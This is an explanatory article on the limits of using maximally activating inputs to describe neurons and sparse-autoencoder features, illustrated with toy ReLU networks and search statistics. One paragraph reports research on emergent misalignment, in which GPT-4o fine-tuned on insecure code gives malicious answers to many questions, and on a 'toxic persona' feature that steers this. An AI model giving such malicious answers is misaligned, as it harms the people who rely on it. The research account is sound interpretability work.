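# Limits of maximally activating inputs as descriptions of what a neuron computes

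## What a maximally activating input is and how it is used

A maximally activating input is the input that produces the highest output from a given unit of an artificial neural network. For an image classifier, it may be a photograph or a computer-generated pattern. For a language model, it is a passage of text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, use these inputs to describe what a unit computes. If the image that activates a unit most shows a dog's face, they tend to call the unit a dog-face detector.

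*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this practice to Hubel and Wiesel's neuroscience experiments in the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from cells in its primary visual cortex, and found that one cell fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. In an artificial network, the experimenter can measure every unit's activation exactly, on as many inputs as the available computing power allows.

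### Neurons, activations and peaks

A neuron, or unit, takes in numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, gives an example in which the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function, here ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is 0.666.

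Each layer computes from the one before it, so once training has fixed the weights, a neuron's output depends only on the network's input x. Any neuron, however deep, can therefore be written as a function f(x), whose value is the neuron's activation on x. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each filter produces a whole map of values. Most work on maximally activating inputs treats the entire filter, or channel, as the neuron and sums or averages its map into one number, though some researchers use "neuron" for a single position in the map. In a language model, a neuron is usually one hidden unit in an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word in this sense and measure the activation after the nonlinear function.

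An activation is highest only relative to a set of inputs, called the input domain, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The global maximum is an input that activates the neuron at least as strongly as any other input in the domain. The dataset maximum is the input that activates it most in a particular collection, and its activation may be well below that of the global maximum. A local maximum, or peak, is an input that activates the neuron at least as strongly as any nearby input.

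The usual way to climb towards a peak is gradient ascent. The gradient lists how fast the activation changes as each component of the input changes, and the procedure repeatedly moves the input a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The position of the searcher is that of a walker in thick fog who always steps uphill. The walker reaches a summit but cannot tell whether a higher one stands elsewhere. All the starting points that lead to the same summit form its basin of attraction. Basins belong to the search procedure as well as to the neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the journal Distill, notes that rescaling the directions of the search stretches or shrinks the basins while leaving the peaks where they were. Nor can anyone lift the fog by drawing the landscape, since even a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

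### Ranking a dataset and optimising an input

The simplest way to find a neuron's maximally activating inputs is to run the network over a dataset, record the neuron's activation on each item, and keep the items with the highest activations. Nguyen and colleagues report that keeping nine images per neuron is common practice. These are real inputs, so they are easy to look at, but they still need interpretation. If a neuron's top image shows a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from that image alone whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch.

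Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, raised the same difficulty, along with the awkward choice of how many images to keep and how to combine them. They also saw no reason to restrict the search to images that someone had already collected. They proposed instead to solve

x⋆ = arg max f(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

that is, to find the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed norm, or overall length, ρ. They named the technique activation maximization. Without a bound of some kind the problem may have no answer, since one can often raise an activation indefinitely by making the input larger. Their procedure began with random pixel values and took a step along the gradient. It then rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. They let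 pixel values leave the range found in the training images, because enforcing that range on handwritten digits gave worse results. Their input domain was thus a sphere in pixel space, and much of that sphere consists of things no camera or pen would produce.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still sets up nearly the same problem, with the same warning that gradient ascent can only be expected to reach a local maximum. The restrictions on the image have changed most. *Feature Visualization* shows that an unrestricted search on a modern image classifier tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but that people cannot interpret. Researchers therefore maximise f(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or search only among images that a second network can generate. *SALVE* (2025), for instance,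 penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

These measures produce far more legible pictures, but the input that maximises f(x) − R(x) generally differs from the one that maximises f(x). A published visualization therefore usually shows a compromise between high activation and what the designer of the penalty considers a reasonable image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this criticism of hand-designed penalties, which may introduce biases from outside the network.

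Optimisation is nevertheless clearly more helpful than ranking a dataset for separating what causes a high activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. It works less directly on language models because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be moved a small step along a gradient. Descriptions of language-model neurons therefore mostly start from ranked passages.

### Why one input can describe a linear neuron

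Erhan and colleagues justified their objective modestly. A pattern that drives a unit to its maximum, they wrote, "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". For a neuron in the first layer the argument is exact, provided that one takes the activation as they did, before the nonlinear function. Such a neuron computes

f(x) = w · x + b

where w is its list of weights and b a constant. The product w · x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos α, with α the angle between the two vectors. If the norm of x is fixed at ρ, only the angle can vary, and the activation is highest when x points the same way as w:

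x⋆ = ρ w / ‖w‖

The maximising input is the weight vector, rescaled, so an image of it shows the weights. It is the only peak, and gradient ascent finds it from almost any starting point.

More than that, the peak fixes the activation everywhere else. Rearranging the formulas gives

f(x) = b + (f(x⋆) − b) (x⋆ · x) / ρ²

so anyone who knows the maximising input, its activation and the constant b can work out the response to any input at all. The neuron from Feucht and Bau's notes shows this in numbers, if its three incoming values are the network's own input. The input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) has a norm of about 0.75. Among inputs of that norm the maximiser is roughly (0.24, −0.01, 0.71), with an activation of 0.798. Putting these values into the formula with b = 0 gives back 0.666 for the original input. A ReLU applied afterwards would not move the peak.

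The argument fails for a neuron one layer deeper. Suppose the neuron adds up the outputs of several first-layer units with weights v, and each of those units passes its sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then f(x) = v · σ(Wx), where W holds the first-layer weights. In the gradient, which Erhan and colleagues give, each first-layer unit's contribution is multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the unit's output. This factor is largest when s is one half and close to zero when s is near 0 or 1. As the input changes, some first-layer units therefore nearly stop contributing to the gradient and others start to contribute.

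In effect, the neuron has a different weight vector at every point of the input domain. At a peak on the sphere the gradient lies along the input, so the maximising input still shows a weight vector, but only the one that applies at that point. A different one may apply elsewhere, so the formula that recovered all the other activations no longer works. Erhan and colleagues noted that the problem is also non-convex, so it may have many local maxima. Where a search found several, they suggested averaging them, keeping the highest or displaying them all. In their small networks they mostly found one pattern per neuron, which surprised them.

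### Neurons with several kinds of input, and learned features

Researchers soon found neurons in larger image networks that one pattern could not adequately describe. Nguyen and colleagues cite a face-detecting unit that responds to both human and lion faces. They call the distinct kinds of input that strongly activate one neuron its facets. Human and lion faces have something in common, but *Feature Visualization* presents a neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, whose optimised inputs show cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when its facets seem unrelated. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a common explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them.

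If that is right, single neurons are poor units to describe, and many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active components from a very large set. Each component is called a feature and, like a neuron, has an activation on every input. Researchers describe features with the same methods they used for neurons. Feldhus and Kopf describe one process for both, starting with the texts that activate the unit most, and *SALVE* applies activation maximization, already used on neurons, to the features of an image model.

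Researchers again disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic examples. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many language-model neurons take strongly negative values as well as positive ones, so a maximum shows only one end of their range. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. That result is compatible with a neuron firing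 for unrelated reasons on different occasions, which is what matters when interpreting its top examples.

Researchers still routinely use top examples to study large models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why OpenAI's GPT-4o gives malicious answers to a wide range of questions after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. From 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features, they picked 1,000 whose activation had risen after such training, then narrowed these to the ten with the most control over the behaviour. To find out what the ten represented, they examined the web and chat texts that activated each one most. They named one the "toxic persona" feature, largely because its top web texts were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Separate experiments support the claim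 that this feature controls the behaviour. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed them.

Without a test of that kind, quite different features can look alike from their top examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, calls reading the top examples the standard way to characterise a learned feature, then describes two features whose top examples both come from computer code about the colour green. Both were active when researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other didn't change it. The second feature was tied to the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

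They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked a language model to guess which member of each group would affect the answer to a given prompt. Given only the top examples, the model scored 0.457 on average, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. The test was rather small, and it was hard because the features in each group were chosen to look alike. It also tested a feature's effect on the output, which top examples don't measure.

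### Finding the maximum and describing the neuron

A description drawn from maximally activating inputs can fail because the search missed the true maximum. Even a very large dataset may not contain it. Tigges and colleagues recently wrote short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to another model, which composed text to match. That text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

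The other failure can occur even when the search finds the global maximum. If a picture of a car were proven to be the global maximum of the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, "car detector" would still be a bad description of that neuron. Conversely, a search that stops at a low peak does little harm if all the neuron's peaks show the same sort of thing. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their model have either a single mode, meaning one group of related functions, or one that far outweighs the rest, while some have several. Determining which kind a given neuron is requires looking at its activations away from the maximum, which a better optimiser does not provide.

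## A small network in which the highest peak misleads

Searching the data and gradient ascent can both mislead, even when a neuron's activation depends on only one number. In this example, the network's input x is a number between 0 and 10. A hidden layer of nine ReLUs takes x as input, and a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of their outputs. Its activation f(x) consists of three separate peaks. The tallest is where there are no data, and the top examples in the data all come from one of the other two.

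### Building a peak from three ReLUs

The function ReLU(x − p) is zero up to x = p and then rises with slope 1. Adding a · ReLU(x − p) to a graph therefore changes nothing to the left of p and raises the slope by a to the right. *Finite Element Representation Network (FERN) for Operator Learning* (2025) uses this to write any one-variable graph made of straight segments as a sum of ReLUs, where each ReLU's weight is the change in slope at one joint.

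A tent with its centre at c, half-width w and height h has four slopes from left to right: 0, h/w, −h/w and 0 again. The changes are h/w, −2h/w and h/w, so three ReLUs are enough:

T(x) = (h/w) · ( ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w) )

DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, give the same formula for tents with unequal sides, which they call hat functions. The example neuron is the sum of three symmetrical ones:

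- Tent A has its centre at 2, half-width 2 and height 3. It covers the inputs from 0 to 4, and its three weights are 1.5, −3 and 1.5.
- Tent B has its centre at 6, half-width 1.5 and height 4. It covers the inputs from 4.5 to 7.5, with weights of about 2.67, −5.33 and 2.67.
- Tent C has its centre at 9, half-width 0.25 and height 10. It covers only the inputs from 8.75 to 9.25, with weights 40, −80 and 40.

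The tents do not overlap, so at any input at most one of them is above zero.

### What the dataset shows

Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 8, for instance the 800 inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 7.99. The dataset maximum is x = 6, the top of B, with an activation of 4. The global maximum is x = 9, the top of C, with an activation of 10. More data from the same range would not narrow the gap between these activations.

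The top examples are misleading even about the range that the data cover. Tent A never exceeds 3. Tent B exceeds 3 wherever

4 − (8/3) |x − 6| > 3

which holds for inputs within 0.375 of 6. That interval contains 75 of the data points, from 5.63 to 6.37, and they are the top 75 of the 800. The 76th is x = 2, the top of A. Someone who followed the common practice of keeping nine examples would see inputs from 5.96 to 6.04 and conclude that the neuron responds to values near 6. Keeping fifty would not change that conclusion.

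Yet A is active on 399 of the data points and B on only 299. A's and B's activations each sum to 600 over the dataset. The top examples therefore leave out half of the neuron's total activation and more than half of the inputs that activate it.

Deleting C's three ReLUs would not change any activation in the dataset, so no analysis of the 800 values can distinguish this neuron from one without the third peak.

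*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that the number of queries needed to learn a ReLU network's output at every input, to within a fixed error, grows exponentially with the number of input variables. This holds even if the observer knows the network's size and a limit on its weights, though not the weights themselves, and can query any input, choosing each query based on earlier answers. For 15 input variables, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an error of 1/1024, the number of queries exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If the observer only has to be right on average, the number grows polynomially. An observer can therefore predict a network well on average and still be wrong at particular inputs.

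The theorem is about the worst network of a given size, and reconstructing a whole function is harder than finding its highest point. Interpretability researchers also usually have the weights. Anyone who read the weights of the three-tent neuron would notice the −80 and look near x = 9, although in larger networks it is hard to prove from the weights that a maximum is global. Depth also makes steep slopes harder to spot in the weights, because slopes multiply from layer to layer. Six layers with weights of 2 can produce a slope of 64, steeper than C, even though no single weight stands out.

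### Height, basin and share of activation

Gradient ascent does not depend on the dataset, so it can reach C. Suppose it starts at a point chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 10 and takes very small steps. From anywhere under a tent, it climbs to the top of that tent. The basin of A is therefore 4 units wide, or 40 percent of the domain. The basin of B covers 30 percent and that of C covers 5 percent.

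The remaining 25 percent is flat ground between and beyond the tents. The gradient is zero there, so the search stays where it started. Most points on flat ground are technically local maxima, since no nearby input gives a higher activation, but none is a peak in any useful sense. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) makes a similar reservation about search over discrete choices, where basins divide up the whole space only if there is no plateau.

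Each start misses C with probability 0.95, so n independent starts all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. A researcher therefore needs 59 runs of gradient ascent for a 95 percent chance of finding the global maximum of this nine-ReLU function. Ten runs would miss it about 60 percent of the time. Starting from data points is a natural way to keep the search near realistic inputs, but it would never find C because no data point lies in C's basin.

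The three peaks rank differently depending on what one measures:

| | Height | Basin, as share of the domain | Share of total activation, 0 to 10 | Share of total activation, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40% | 41.4% | 50% |
| B | 4 | 30% | 41.4% | 50% |
| C | 10 | 5% | 17.2% | 0% |
| Flat ground | – | 25% | 0% | 0% |

A peak's height h determines whether it is the maximum, and the width of its basin, 2w, determines how often a search with small steps finds it. Its share of activation depends on the area under the tent, hw. None of these quantities alone determines the others. Doubling the height of C would leave its basin at 5 percent. Halving its width instead would leave C the global maximum but raise the number of starts needed from 59 to 119.

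So repeated arrival at the same peak is evidence that its basin is large, not that the peak is high. Finding peak C also does not describe the neuron well. "Responds to values near 9" correctly describes the global maximum, but it applies to only 5 percent of the domain and none of the data.

### How peaks multiply with the number of inputs

In one dimension, a researcher who knew that no tent was narrower than C could be certain to hit every basin by starting from 21 evenly spaced points, less than half a unit apart. A grid with the same spacing over ten inputs has 21¹⁰ points, or about 17 trillion.

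The peaks can multiply just as fast. Take d inputs, each between 0 and 1, so that the input domain is a d-dimensional cube, and let

f(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| + ε Σᵢ (xᵢ − ½)

where ε is a small positive number. The first sum rewards each input for being far from one half, in either direction. The second tilts the function slightly towards 1. Two ReLUs per input produce both terms, since

|t| + εt = (1 + ε) ReLU(t) + (1 − ε) ReLU(−t)

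and so the whole function takes 2d ReLUs.

At a corner of the cube, every input is 0 or 1. Moving any input away from its end of the range lowers f, so every corner is a local maximum. There are no other local maxima, because any input strictly between 0 and 1 can be moved in some direction that raises f. The network therefore has 2^d local maxima, which is 1,048,576 for d = 20, where it uses forty ReLUs. A corner with k ones has activation d/2 + ε(k − d/2), so the single global maximum is the corner where all inputs are 1.

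Gradient ascent with small steps, confined to the cube, pushes each input towards the nearer end of its range. The search therefore reaches each corner from an equal share of the cube, 1 in 1,048,576, and finding the highest one with 95 percent probability takes about 3.1 million random starts. With ε = 0.01 the peaks range only from 9.9 to 10.1, so a search that stops at an arbitrary corner loses almost nothing in activation, but it may give a much poorer description of the neuron. If the inputs are pixels, for example, the lowest peak is an all-black image and the highest an all-white one.

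Because the inputs in this formula don't interact, anyone who can read it can find the maximum at once by treating each input separately. This doesn't work for functions in general. *Construction of Difficult Linearly Constrained Concave Minimization Problems* shows how to build, for any set of corners of a polytope (a flat-sided solid such as a cube), a smooth function that has a local minimum at each of those corners, with almost exactly the values one chooses. Negating the function turns these minima into peaks of arbitrary height, with no pattern that shows which is highest, though a network might need far more than 2d ReLUs to approximate such a function.

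Depth can multiply peaks even when a network has only one input. DeVore and colleagues describe an example, due to Telgarsky, that composes a tent-shaped function with itself. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second identical tent applied to this output therefore rises and falls twice, producing two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. With two ReLUs per layer, L layers produce 2^(L−1) peaks, so 40 ReLUs produce 524,288. DeVore and colleagues add that the many joints between segments in such a network cannot be placed freely, because the slopes of the segments depend on one another.

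An isolated peak like C is harder to build when there are several inputs. With two or more, a single hidden layer can't produce a function that is zero everywhere outside a bounded region, as DeVore and colleagues prove. Each ReLU folds the graph along an entire line or plane that runs on for ever, and the other folds cannot cancel it everywhere. One more layer is enough. Give each of d inputs a tent T(xᵢ) of height 1 that spans the whole range from 0 to 1, and compute

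ReLU( T(x₁) + … + T(x_d) − (d − 1) )

The neuron's output is above zero only where all the tents are near their tops. It has one peak, at the centre of the cube, and the peak's base fills 1/d! of the cube's volume, or one part in 3,628,800 for ten inputs. The output is flat everywhere outside the base, so a search from a random start almost never has a gradient to follow, even though each tent is as wide as it could be. Training may not produce such neurons, but the architecture allows them.

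### Why convexity does not help when maximising

The cube function is convex, which in optimisation usually means the problem is easy. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if that line never runs above it. The course notes *convex sets* list operations that keep a function convex, including taking the larger of two convex functions and adding convex functions with non-negative weights. A first-layer ReLU is the larger of zero and a linear function, so any sum of these ReLUs with non-negative weights is convex, including the cube function. The three-tent neuron is not convex, because each tent needs a negative weight in the middle to turn the graph back down.

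Convexity rules out separate valleys, and concavity rules out separate peaks. To see the second, suppose that f is concave and has a local maximum at p, and that some other input q has a higher activation. Walk in a straight line from p towards q. After a fraction λ of the way,

f((1 − λ)p + λq) ≥ (1 − λ) f(p) + λ f(q) > f(p)

This holds for every λ above zero, so there are inputs arbitrarily close to p with a higher activation, and p is not a local maximum. A concave function can have a flat top, but it cannot have two peaks with a dip between them. The argument works only if the whole line segment from p to q lies in the input domain, which is true for a cube.

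For a convex function the first inequality is reversed. The activation between p and q may be well below its value at either point, as it is between two corners of the cube. Convexity guarantees only that the highest value occurs at an extreme point of the domain, here a corner. That reduces the candidates from infinitely many to 2^d, which is still a very large number. *Quadratic functions with exponential number of local maxima* (1986) treats quadratic functions on the same cube, for which finding the global maximum is NP-hard. This means that an efficient algorithm for every case would yield one for every problem in the class NP, and nobody knows of such an algorithm.

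In *Beyond local optimality conditions*, Ben-Tal and Roos (2021) propose a method for maximising convex functions that climbs to a local maximum, and they stress that how good this maximum is depends entirely on the starting point. Their rule of thumb is to start far from the function's minimum, because the maximum tends to lie far from it and the minimum of a convex function is easy to find. They acknowledge that the rule can fail. In the cube example, the minimum is at the centre and all the corners are equally far from it in ordinary distance, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

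The usual terminology obscures this. Nguyen and colleagues, like most writers on the subject, call activation maximisation a non-convex problem, following the convention of stating optimisation problems as minimisations, so that maximising f becomes minimising −f. The problem is non-convex because f is not concave. The linear neuron w · x + b caused no trouble because it is concave as well as convex.

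Concavity is sufficient for a single peak but not necessary. A bell curve has one peak but isn't concave, because its tails bend upwards. A neuron that isn't concave may therefore still have only one peak, but we have to establish this without relying on concavity. *A theory on the absence of spurious optimality* (Josz, Ouyang et al., 2018) studies continuous functions whose local optima are all global, and applies the results to non-convex problems.

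### A basin belongs to the search as well as to the neuron

The 5 percent figure for the basin of C is based on very small steps, no momentum and starting points spread evenly over x. Changing any of these changes the figure, even though the neuron stays the same. *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization* (2024), for example, includes the sequence of step sizes in its definition of a basin.

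Step size matters most for steep, narrow peaks. Gradient ascent moves the input by η times the slope. The slope is 1.5 on A and 40 on C, so with η = 0.1 a step is 0.15 on A and 4 on C, which is far more than C's whole width. A search that starts at 8.9 jumps past the end of the domain, is clipped back to 10 and stays there because the slope is zero. One that starts at 9.1 jumps to 5.1 and climbs B. A search ends at C only if it lands exactly on C's summit.

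| Step size η | A | B | C | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.006 | 40% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 30% | 2% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 32.5% | 0% | 27.5% |

In the middle row, η = 0.01, so each step on C is 0.4 long. A search from 8.8 alternates between 9.2 and 8.8 and never leaves the tent. A search from 8.95, much nearer the summit, goes to 9.35, which is outside the tent, and does not return. The basin is therefore reduced to two narrow intervals at the feet of the tent and excludes the inputs closest to the global maximum. A smaller step size can keep the full basin, but then climbing A from its foot takes more than 200 steps.

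Something similar happens in training, where the search is over a network's weights. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) found a sharp convex region around the best solutions to one small classification problem, but only with the smallest steps tried, because larger ones easily stepped over it. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, analysed the simpler task of factorising a matrix. They proved that close to the largest step size at which descent still converges, starting points arbitrarily close together can lead to very different solutions, so specifying the start more precisely does not improve a prediction of where the search will end. The outcome is stable with smaller steps.

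Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one, which usually speeds up a search. On C it can have the same effect as too large a step. With η = 0.005, plain gradient ascent from 9.24 stays on the tent. It moves to 9.04, crosses the summit to 8.84 and then alternates between those two points. If each step also includes 90 percent of the previous one, the second step is 0.38 long instead of 0.2 and takes the search to 8.66, off the tent. Momentum then carries the search across the flat ground and past the summit of B, before it turns back at about 5.27 and settles at B. Momentum can also help, since plain gradient ascent would never have crossed that flat ground.

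Physicists have measured such effects in energy landscapes, where the search is for minima. In *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms*, Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) started several algorithms from the same 170,607 arrangements of three particles, a system with four minima. They used steepest descent with tiny steps as the reference. FIRE, a method with momentum, reached a different minimum than the reference on 3.68 percent of starts with its steps capped at 0.1, and on 11.23 percent with a cap of 0.5. BFGS, which estimates curvature from its earlier steps, did so on 23.45 percent. Smaller steps didn't always reduce the mismatch. One version of a related method differed from the reference on 14.75 percent of starts with a cap of 0.05 and on 10.13 percent with a cap of 0.2.

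The disagreement grows with dimension. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, repeated the comparison for packings of soft disks, using a much more accurate solver as the reference. Beyond about 64 disks, or 126 dimensions, FIRE and a relative of BFGS almost never reached the minimum that exact steepest descent would reach from the same random start. The fast methods ended at slightly lower energies on average, so the mismatch is not a problem for someone who only wants an extreme value, but it matters to anyone who counts how often a search reaches each peak and treats the counts as a property of the landscape. A neuron's landscape may be less rugged than that of a disk packing, but even a small image has several hundred dimensions.

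The choice of coordinates changes what "a random start" means. Suppose the search over the three-tent neuron varies z, with x = z², and draws its starts uniformly in z. Small values of x become more likely, so A's share of starts rises from 40 to about 63 percent and C's falls from 5 to about 2.6 percent. Finding C with 95 percent probability now takes 113 starts.

With more than one input, the coordinates also change the direction of each step. If x = Sz for some invertible matrix S, a gradient step in z moves x by

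η S Sᵀ ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the ordinary gradient. This still points uphill, and it is zero only where the gradient is zero, so smooth peaks inside the domain stay where they were. But the route differs. If the gradient is (3, 1), an ordinary step changes mainly the first input. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of three turns the direction into (3, 9), which changes mainly the second. A search that starts near the border between two basins may then climb the other peak.

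Published feature visualizations combine all these choices. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam, which uses momentum and rescales the step for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. The search ran over the image's frequencies instead of its pixels, with the colours transformed to remove their correlations. The article leaves open whether these coordinates lead the search to a different peak or only get it to the same one sooner. Activation was still improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not yet reached a peak. On the other hand, the new coordinates still reduced high-frequency patterns in the images when all other restrictions were switched off.

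## Searching a dataset for the strongest activation

Ranking a dataset's inputs by activation gives an exact result for that dataset and avoids the problems with step sizes and local maxima that complicate gradient ascent. How much this result reveals about the neuron depends on which corpus is searched, how much of it is searched, how the many activations on one input are reduced to a single score, and how many top examples are kept.

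van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use a typical recent set-up. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from a corpus, ran a language model and its sparse autoencoder on them, and kept the ten sequences that activated each feature most. A second language model then wrote a description of the feature from those ten. They counted a feature as active only if its maximum passed a threshold, which was 0.1 for the small model Pythia-160M and 100 for the larger Apertus-8B. Activations in the two models differ that much in scale, so a figure such as 50 means little unless one knows the model.

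### Turning many activations into one score

To rank whole images or passages, the researcher has to reduce a neuron's activations at each position in an image, or on each token in a passage, to one number, usually the maximum or the mean.

Ranking images by their highest activation at any position can give the opposite order from ranking them by their mean activation across positions. Suppose a neuron's activation map is 14 × 14, or 196 positions. One image contains a small object that produces an activation of 10 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, and another has a faint texture that produces 1 everywhere. The first image ranks higher by maximum, 10 to 1, but the second ranks higher by mean, 1 to about 0.05. The same neuron may therefore look like an object detector under one rule and a texture detector under the other. Ranking the dataset both ways and comparing the lists reveals the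 problem with little extra computation.

A third option is to sample one position at random from each image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this for a million images in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, avoiding the edges. This suited their purpose of mapping what a whole layer commonly represents, and they found that 100,000 samples were often enough. It would be a poor way to look for a maximum, because if an object covers 4 of the 196 positions, a random position misses it 98 percent of the time.

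How to score a passage of text depends largely on how long a stretch the neuron or feature responds to. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local features, which activate sharply on single tokens, from global ones, such as a feature for French, whose activation can extend over a paragraph. The highest activation on any token is a sensible score for local features. The mean across tokens is probably better for global ones, because an English passage with one unusually French-looking word shouldn't outrank a page of French.

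The strongest activation can also occur on a token that nobody wrote, because many language models put a special token at the beginning of every text. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used the public database Neuronpedia to study sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B. They found some whose listed maximum occurs only on this beginning-of-text token. One feature, which an automatic system had described as "monetary values and financial information", has an activation of 156 there. Another, supposedly for the word "this", reaches 245. The activations of such features on ordinary text can be orders of magnitude lower. Ronge and colleagues list eight examples from four layers, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

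These maxima are real, but they are unrelated to money or the word "this". Llama processes each token using only the tokens before it, and the beginning-of-text token has none before it, so a feature's activation on that token is the same in every passage. If the ranking includes the token, all passages tie and the top examples are an arbitrary selection. This is easy to spot because every example shows the same value at its first token. If the ranking leaves the token out but the listed maximum includes it, the examples may still be informative, but ordinary activations look negligible as a percentage of that maximum.

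The descriptions may still be sound. When Ronge and colleagues amplified or suppressed two of these features, the model's output often changed as the description suggested, though somewhat erratically. Activity on the special token is not necessarily a fault either, since their well-behaved coffee feature is about as active there as on text about coffee. The simplest remedy is to exclude special tokens from the search and report the maximum over ordinary text.

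### How many inputs to search

Suppose that inputs of a certain kind make up a fraction p of some source, and that a researcher draws N inputs from it independently. Each draw misses the kind with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one turns up is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the same calculation as for random starts and a basin of attraction. The middle column below shows the result for a kind with p equal to one in a million. The last column shows the chance of finding ten or more, enough to fill a list of ten top examples.

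| Inputs searched | At least one | At least ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 15.7 million | over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a search needs about 3/p inputs to find a rare kind of input and about 16/p to fill the list with it. Between those sizes, the top of the list may hold one or two inputs of the rare kind, followed by eight or nine of a more common kind. A reader who dismisses the first one or two as flukes discards the inputs that activate the neuron most.

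If the corpus excludes a kind of input, p is zero and so is the chance of finding it, however large N is. A neuron that responds most to Finnish will appear to respond to something else if the corpus contains only English. The formula also assumes independent draws, which real corpora rarely provide. Passages from one document resemble each other, and web pages contain text copied from other pages, so a million passages from 10,000 documents may be equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws.

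Searching more of a dataset raises the highest activation found only slowly, even for common kinds of input. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured this on image classifiers using the 1,431,167 images in the ImageNet collection. For AlexNet's goldfish output unit, the highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 random images and 40.55 in the whole collection. Both images were photographs of goldfish. An image that their search procedure evolved in 10,000 trials reached 72.42. The collection includes AlexNet's training images, so none of the images the network learned from produced more than 56 percent of the evolved image's activation. The global maximum may be higher still.

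Xiao and Kreiman found that the highest activation in a random sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample's size. For the goldfish unit, a sample 143 times as large raised the highest activation by 9.88, or about 4.6 for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, matching the evolved image would take some 13 trillion photographs. This is a crude extrapolation from two measurements on one unit, but it suggests that collecting more photographs is an impractical way to close the gap. Xiao and Kreiman also sampled 100 units in each of 28 layers from seven networks, and in 26 of those layers evolved images reliably beat the best of the 1.4 million photographs.

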